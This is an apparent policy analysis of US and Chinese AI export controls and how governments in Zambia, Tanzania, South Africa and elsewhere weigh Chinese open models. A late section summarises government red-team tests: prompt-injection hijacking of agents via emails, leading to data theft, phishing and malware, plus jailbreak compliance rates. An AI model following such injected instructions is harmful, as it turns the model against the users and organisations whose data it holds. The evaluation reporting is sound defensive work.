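OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using American models to train their own, a technique called distillation. China's commerce ministry credits the companies' progress to long-term research and investment, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since a developer can invent new methods and still learn from a competitor's answers. To the extent the accusation is right, countries that download Chinese models get some American know-how for free, and better defences against distillation would make future Chinese releases weaker or later.

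In October the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. On 21 October the Chinese ministry, which had published its own draft controls five days earlier, accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

The order to American agencies doesn't bind ministries in countries such as Zambia or Bangladesh. It could affect them if the US government extended it to contractors and aid recipients, since many poor countries run health programmes with foreign money.

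The effect of sanctions depends on their type. The Entity List limits what suppliers may sell to a listed company, but it doesn't prohibit people from using that company's models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack in July 2026. Treasury sanctions that block a company's property would do more damage. American cloud companies and model-sharing sites would probably have to drop its models, and foreign banks might refuse to process payments for its API. A ministry that already had the weights, however, could keep running them.

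Chips give Washington more influence over other countries' use of Chinese AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that a new American rule in November stopped Chinese developers from renting American computing power in data centres outside China. The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. A university in one of those countries might now need Washington's permission to get its own Nvidia servers, whether it wanted to run a large Chinese model or an American open one.

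The rule could also reduce the supply of Chinese models. Rhodium estimates that in 2027 the United States would have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms under a lenient policy, and 12 times as much with strict enforcement and an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It expects the actual ratio to fall between the two. If Chinese companies had to choose between training new models and serving customers, American chip controls might delay a larger number of open releases than Beijing's automatic licences would.

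### The two governments' rules compared

The US government and China's commerce ministry would each have the power to keep a leading model from foreigners, but they control different things.

| | United States | China, under the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Any company that officials notify | Any company exporting a restricted technology |
| Who is barred without one | In June, all foreign nationals | Recipients outside China |
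| Online use | Treated as an export in June | Not an export |
| Weights already published | Generally exempt | Exempt |
| New open weights | No licence unless officials demand one | Automatic licence above the limits |
| Private copy of a closed model | No general requirement, but officials can impose one | Ordinary licence above the limits |
| Special treatment | In June, approved American organisations and their foreign staff | Developers' own overseas clouds and members of WAICO |
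| Notice | None in June | A month for public comments |

China's draft is more lenient about online use. If both governments keep to what they have said or done so far, a ministry using Moonshot's API would be less likely to lose access than one using Anthropic's newest model. But neither government has promised not to cut off foreign users, and Beijing could order a company to do so without relying on the export catalogue. The American record also looks less worrying for cheap models, because the June order covered two of the most advanced models in the world, and services like the nurses' chatbot rarely need models that advanced.

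China's draft export restrictions are stricter on new open models than current American practice. Google can publish the next Gemma without an export licence, while Moonshot would need one to release a successor to Kimi K3. If licensed, that successor would still give foreigners more than Gemma would, because Google keeps its largest models closed.

Companies can withdraw models without a government order. On 10 September DeepSeek told customers that it would answer requests for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash from 14 September, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). A ministry that had spent months testing V4 Pro with its nurses would have had four days to check the replacement. But because V4 Pro's weights were public, the ministry could have kept using the model through another host or run it itself, which Fable 5's users could not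 do in June.

China's draft rules reduce this contrast but do not eliminate it. Foreign users can keep today's Chinese models, but they now have to trust China's commerce ministry to allow future ones, much as users of American models have to trust the US government. If the ministry began refusing licences for large open models, both countries would offer small models for download and their best models only online. A health ministry would then have little reason to prefer Chinese models, since GPT-6 Luna is already about as cheap as DeepSeek.

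## How governments in developing countries have responded

There is little sign so far that China's proposed export restrictions have made developing countries' governments trust its offer of open models less. No official from a developing country seems to have criticised the restrictions prominently in public, and Zambia and South Africa continued to expand their cooperation with China after the restrictions were first reported in July. But governments like these were already trying not to rely on China alone, and some have doubts about Chinese models for reasons unrelated to export rules.

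### Tanzania, Zambia and Cameroon

Tanzania works with almost everyone and is developing a national model for use with either Chinese or American ones. Nkundwe Mwasaga, the official developing it, told Semafor in Geneva that "America leads the pack" and that China is "just catching up".

Tanzania's diplomats describe the national model as a way to do more than consume foreign technology. Mbelwa Kairuki, the high commissioner in London, told a conference in Cambridge that more than 200 million people speak Kiswahili and that Africa can help create AI, Giliard (2026) reported in *Kairuki* on 1 July. In Geneva a few days later, Tanzania called for inclusive global rules and warned against leaving developing countries behind (Said, 2026, *Tanzania pushes for global AI governance*). It joined the China-led WAICO at the end of July. In September its communications minister said in Seoul that the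 country was preparing to build its own AI data centres (allAfrica, 2026, *Tanzania Plans Ai Data Centres*).

Zambia has closer ties to one Chinese supplier, Huawei. In late May its e-government agency signed an agreement with the company to bring AI services to all 25 ministries. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* (2026) reports that Huawei's academy would train 5,000 Zambian technology workers by 2028. In July Xi offered the same number of training places to all developing countries combined. According to Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership*, Zambia's vice president said the two sides would jointly invest in a national data centre to keep critical data in the country.

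At the signing event, however, the government's chief technology officer, Kasali Musenge, called dependence on outside technical expertise "a form of digital sovereignty risk". If only Huawei's engineers can repair the data centre, the government won't fully control Zambia's health records, even though they will be stored in the country. Training could solve this if it covers more than Huawei's own products.

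In August, about six weeks after Reuters reported the possible restrictions, Zambia and China opened talks on further cooperation in AI infrastructure, skills and local applications. *Zambian Officials Set Sovereignty Conditions While Deepening AI Cooperation With China* (Whitehead, 2026) describes the conditions Zambian officials set to protect the country's sovereignty. The reports from Beijing may have encouraged the officials, but Musenge had made similar demands in May, so the conditions probably reflect an older policy.

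Zambia has some reason to be careful. According to Lingua Sinica, which tracks Chinese influence on foreign media, the Chinese embassy pressed Zambia to cancel RightsCon 2026, a conference on digital rights. An embassy can apply such pressure without supplying any AI, but a government whose ministries all rely on Chinese systems might find it harder to resist.

Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants. The government trained it on its own data and runs it on an IBM mainframe, the director of the country's IT agency told Semafor. Semafor presents this as an alternative to a Chinese-built system, but an agency may also choose IBM because it already has the machine and staff who know how to use it. Either way, limits on China's largest models would hardly affect a project this small.

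### South Africa's neutrality

South Africa is richer than these three countries and has said more explicitly that it wants to work with both sides. Its science minister, Blade Nzimande, met his Chinese counterpart in Shanghai in July, less than two weeks after the Reuters report. He reaffirmed the two countries' cooperation and called Xi's speech deeply insightful, according to SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026). He then met Huawei, which had signed a letter of intent with his department in 2025 (South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei* (2026)).

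Two weeks later South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, rejected the idea that the country must align with Washington or Beijing (van Rooyen, 2026, *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral*). Malatsi has also said that WAICO, which South Africa helped found, imposes no binding commitments.

Neutrality lets South Africa choose between competing offers. Huawei runs three data centres there and has reportedly undercut rivals by more than 90% in some cases, according to Tech Policy Press' *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused*. Microsoft plans to spend 5.4 billion rand (about $300 million) on cloud and AI infrastructure by the end of 2027, after an earlier investment of 20.4 billion rand. South Africa would lose much of its bargaining power if it promised to buy from only one of them.

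In November, a month after Beijing published its draft, South Africa's deputy communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, told a technology festival in Cape Town that "adoption is not the same as ownership". He complained that much of the value of African users' data flows abroad, and wanted Africa to build, own and export technology as well as use it (Tredger, 2026, *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty*). His complaint about data applies to American cloud companies as much as to Chinese ones.

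### Other developing countries and richer adopters

There is less evidence from other countries. A senior Pakistani official spoke at China's session in Geneva, and Brazil and Indonesia joined WAICO. Kenyan officials at the summit were more concerned about a lack of infrastructure. This shows an interest in AI or in good relations with China, but it doesn't show what these governments think of the proposed rules.

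India has moved closer to the United States by joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila, attributes China's openness partly to a desire for prestige and partly to a plan to undermine American companies' revenue and spread Chinese cloud services. Takshashila does not speak for the government, but suspicions like these would give India a reason to keep its distance from China even if China dropped its proposed export restrictions.

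AI-Radar's *The "Open-Weight" Strategy Challenging Silicio Valley* reports that Malaysia announced in 2025 that its national AI system would run on DeepSeek. The government appears to have distanced itself from this soon afterwards, so the announcement is poor evidence that Malaysia depends on a Chinese model.

Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco have more clearly adopted Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama for a regional model, and Semafor cites both as apparently less worried about Chinese AI. But they can afford engineers to test a model, retrain it and replace it if no new version is released. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that a health ministry with three programmers should feel the same.

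### What the lack of public criticism means

The apparent silence from officials is a tentative finding, since they may well have commented in local newspapers or languages that international coverage missed. In Pakistan, The News International covered the draft on the day it appeared, in *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026). It reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba could continue to expand abroad while Beijing gained more oversight, which is unlikely to alarm Pakistani users.

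A government might have good reasons to say nothing. The proposed rules are not final and would not affect models already published. News reports such as AsiaOne's also made clear that the draft excludes access through APIs, so an official who read them could reasonably conclude that the matter was not urgent. Some ministries may not use Chinese models at all.

A worried government might also say nothing publicly. Zambia, for example, would have little to gain from criticising Beijing while it was negotiating over data centres. It could raise its concerns privately or ask Chinese companies to object during the comment period, without creating a public record of its own position.

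Silence is therefore weak evidence that governments don't mind. Suppose half of them were worried, and that 80% of the worried ones and 95% of the others would say nothing in public. The share of worried governments among the silent ones would be

(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%,

only slightly below the 50% assumed at the start. The percentages are invented, but the result would be similar for any numbers that made silence likely in both groups.

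The continued cooperation is better evidence, because it takes some effort and a worried government could have delayed it. It suggests that the July reports did not deter Zambia or South Africa from working with China. But both countries also want data centres, training and cheap equipment, so their cooperation doesn't show that they expect Beijing to keep publishing its best models.

### Why several suppliers are safer than one

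These governments say they want to buy from several suppliers, keep important data at home and avoid depending on any one country. A health ministry, for example, might use a Chinese model daily, keep an American one in reserve, and store patient records on a server that its own staff can maintain.

Reports of Chinese restrictions make this policy more attractive. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 5% chance each year of losing its American supplier. It used to put the risk for its Chinese supplier at 1%, but after reading about the draft it raises this to 5%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year rises from

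0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

Had the ministry relied only on the Chinese supplier, its risk would have risen from 1% to 5%. An American backup would previously have reduced the risk by 0.95 percentage points. It now reduces the risk by 4.75 points, so it is five times as valuable.

However, a ministry that switched completely to the American supplier would still face a 5% risk. China has lost its advantage in this example, but the ministry's best response is to use both suppliers. A ministry that already relies on an American model still gains a great deal by adding a Chinese one.

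The two risks may not be fully independent, because a serious AI-enabled cyberattack could lead Washington and Beijing to restrict their models in the same month. A downloaded copy of either country's model would protect the ministry against that. Using two suppliers makes a complete loss of service less likely, but the ministry has to test both models and will more often have problems with at least one of them.

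Washington may make the policy harder to follow. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would warn 35 countries that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and competing initiatives (carried by The Citizen as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). The countries had signed an American statement on AI in June. Reuters could not establish when officials would send the letter or whether they might change it first. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

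South Africa is not among the 35, and no African country had joined Pax Silica by late August. TechCentral pointed out that countries outside the group could lose investment and chip supplies. Malatsi, when asked how neutrality would protect access to advanced chips, said that it let the government consider everything "free from geopolitical barriers". This doesn't answer the question, because a supplier can still restrict sales to a neutral country. South Africa could bargain with its minerals, though, since it mines roughly 70% of the world's platinum and 38% of its manganese.

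Beijing responded to the American pressure by defending countries' right to choose their partners. On 19 August, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed "camp-based confrontation" on AI. This position fits well with what Malatsi and Mwasaga want. An American ultimatum could improve China's reputation more than another workshop would. But governments that take their right to choose seriously will also buy from China's competitors.

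### Security tests of Chinese models

Governments may also hesitate because they distrust the models themselves. Semafor's reporter left Geneva with the impression that many officials were wary of Chinese models because of their undisclosed training data and their treatment of politically sensitive subjects. If that is why they hesitate, changing the export rules won't persuade them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, has published some of the most detailed tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, an email to a health ministry might look like an invoice but contain an instruction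 to send the patient list to a stranger.

In CAISI's tests, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords in the simulation. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

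These weaknesses are serious, but they don't affect every use equally. A chatbot that only answers nurses' questions can't email anyone, so hijacking it would do limited harm. Hijacking an agent with access to hospital records would be much more dangerous.

Newer Chinese models have resisted hijacking better. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and chose the most effective one for each situation. None succeeded, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

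GLM-5.2 was less reliable at refusing to help attackers. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, also focused on hacking and found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. This worries security officials, but it should worry a clinic less, because a clinic mainly needs to know whether outsiders can turn its own system against it.

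CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to announce that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to treat CAISI's findings with caution, but the favourable ones about GLM-5.2 suggest that the testers were not just looking for faults. The comparison gives closed American models one advantage, because CAISI tested them with their developers' extra filters switched on but ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights on its own servers. A ministry could add filters if it had staff with the skills to do so.

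### Tests of political slant

In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI also measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the models answered 190 questions in their own words. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such narratives as the American models.

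The language of the question strongly affects how often a model agrees with party talking points. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a different, larger set of questions than it had used for DeepSeek, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. Zambian officials who work in English would probably see much less slant than users in China, but the published results don't cover Kiswahili or French.

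There is less recent evidence about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models than about their security. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship. A government choosing between Kimi K3.1 Pro and an American model in late 2026 would therefore have to rely on tests of older models or run its own tests.

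Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, makes a strong case against assuming that open weights solve the problem. A Chinese model on a local server sends no data to China, but it still reflects what it learned in training. The article cites Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely insecure code when the request mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. But the article's claim that political alignment deepens with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Chinese, is hard to reconcile with Kimi K2 Thinking's results.

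### Altering the weights

Samm Sacks replies that Chinese models do not censor information uniformly. She argues that some answer questions abroad that they might refuse in China, and that users can change the restrictions because the weights are open. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes work by the company CTGT that supports her point about changing the restrictions.

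Refusals are easier to remove from a model than slanted answers. Anyone who asks about Tiananmen Square will notice if the model won't discuss it, but an economic agency using the model to study the semiconductor industry may mistake a one-sided account of Taiwan for an ordinary answer. The agency's engineers would have to recognize the slant before they could train the model to correct it. Hidden backdoors, which US officials also fear, would be even harder to find.

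Western models have slants too, as Noema magazine argued in an article that Semafor summarised. The magazine added that open weights at least let users adjust a model to their own circumstances. *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, by Noema's editor, Gardels, argues that closed American models are less adaptable for the rest of the world and far more expensive. The point about adaptability still holds, but the price difference no longer applies to the cheapest models.

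Tests of foreign policy advice give Noema some support. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested seven models, six of them Western, on subjects such as deterrence, alliances and intervention. The models' preferences varied notably, so there was no neutral Western answer to measure Chinese ones against. The researchers later found that DeepSeek-V3 tended to give more escalatory advice. These differences matter little to a nurse asking about malaria, but a foreign ministry in Africa might reasonably want to compare answers from several countries' models.

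### Does distrust explain weak uptake?

Poor connections, cost and lack of skills explain low AI use in poorer countries better than distrust of China does. Microsoft estimates that fewer than one in ten working-age people in several African countries used any generative AI, American or Chinese, early in 2026, and that DeepSeek was more popular in Africa than elsewhere. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* also disputes the idea that censorship keeps users away, even though Chinese law requires AI services to "uphold core socialist values". Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek's models appealed to users because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough.

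Governments may still be more cautious than the public. A student can ignore a strange answer about Taiwan, but a minister has to defend the choice of a system that handles tax or health records. Distrust could therefore explain why some ministries avoid Chinese models while their citizens use DeepSeek on their phones.

This makes the effect of export restrictions hard to measure. A government that drops a Chinese model in 2027 may be worried about future releases, but it may also have read CAISI's security tests, received a better offer from Microsoft or come under pressure from Washington. Contracts and tender documents would be better evidence than speeches. If a ministry started asking Chinese suppliers to guarantee access to later versions, or paying for a second model in case they withheld those versions, that would show that the licence requirement had changed its plans.
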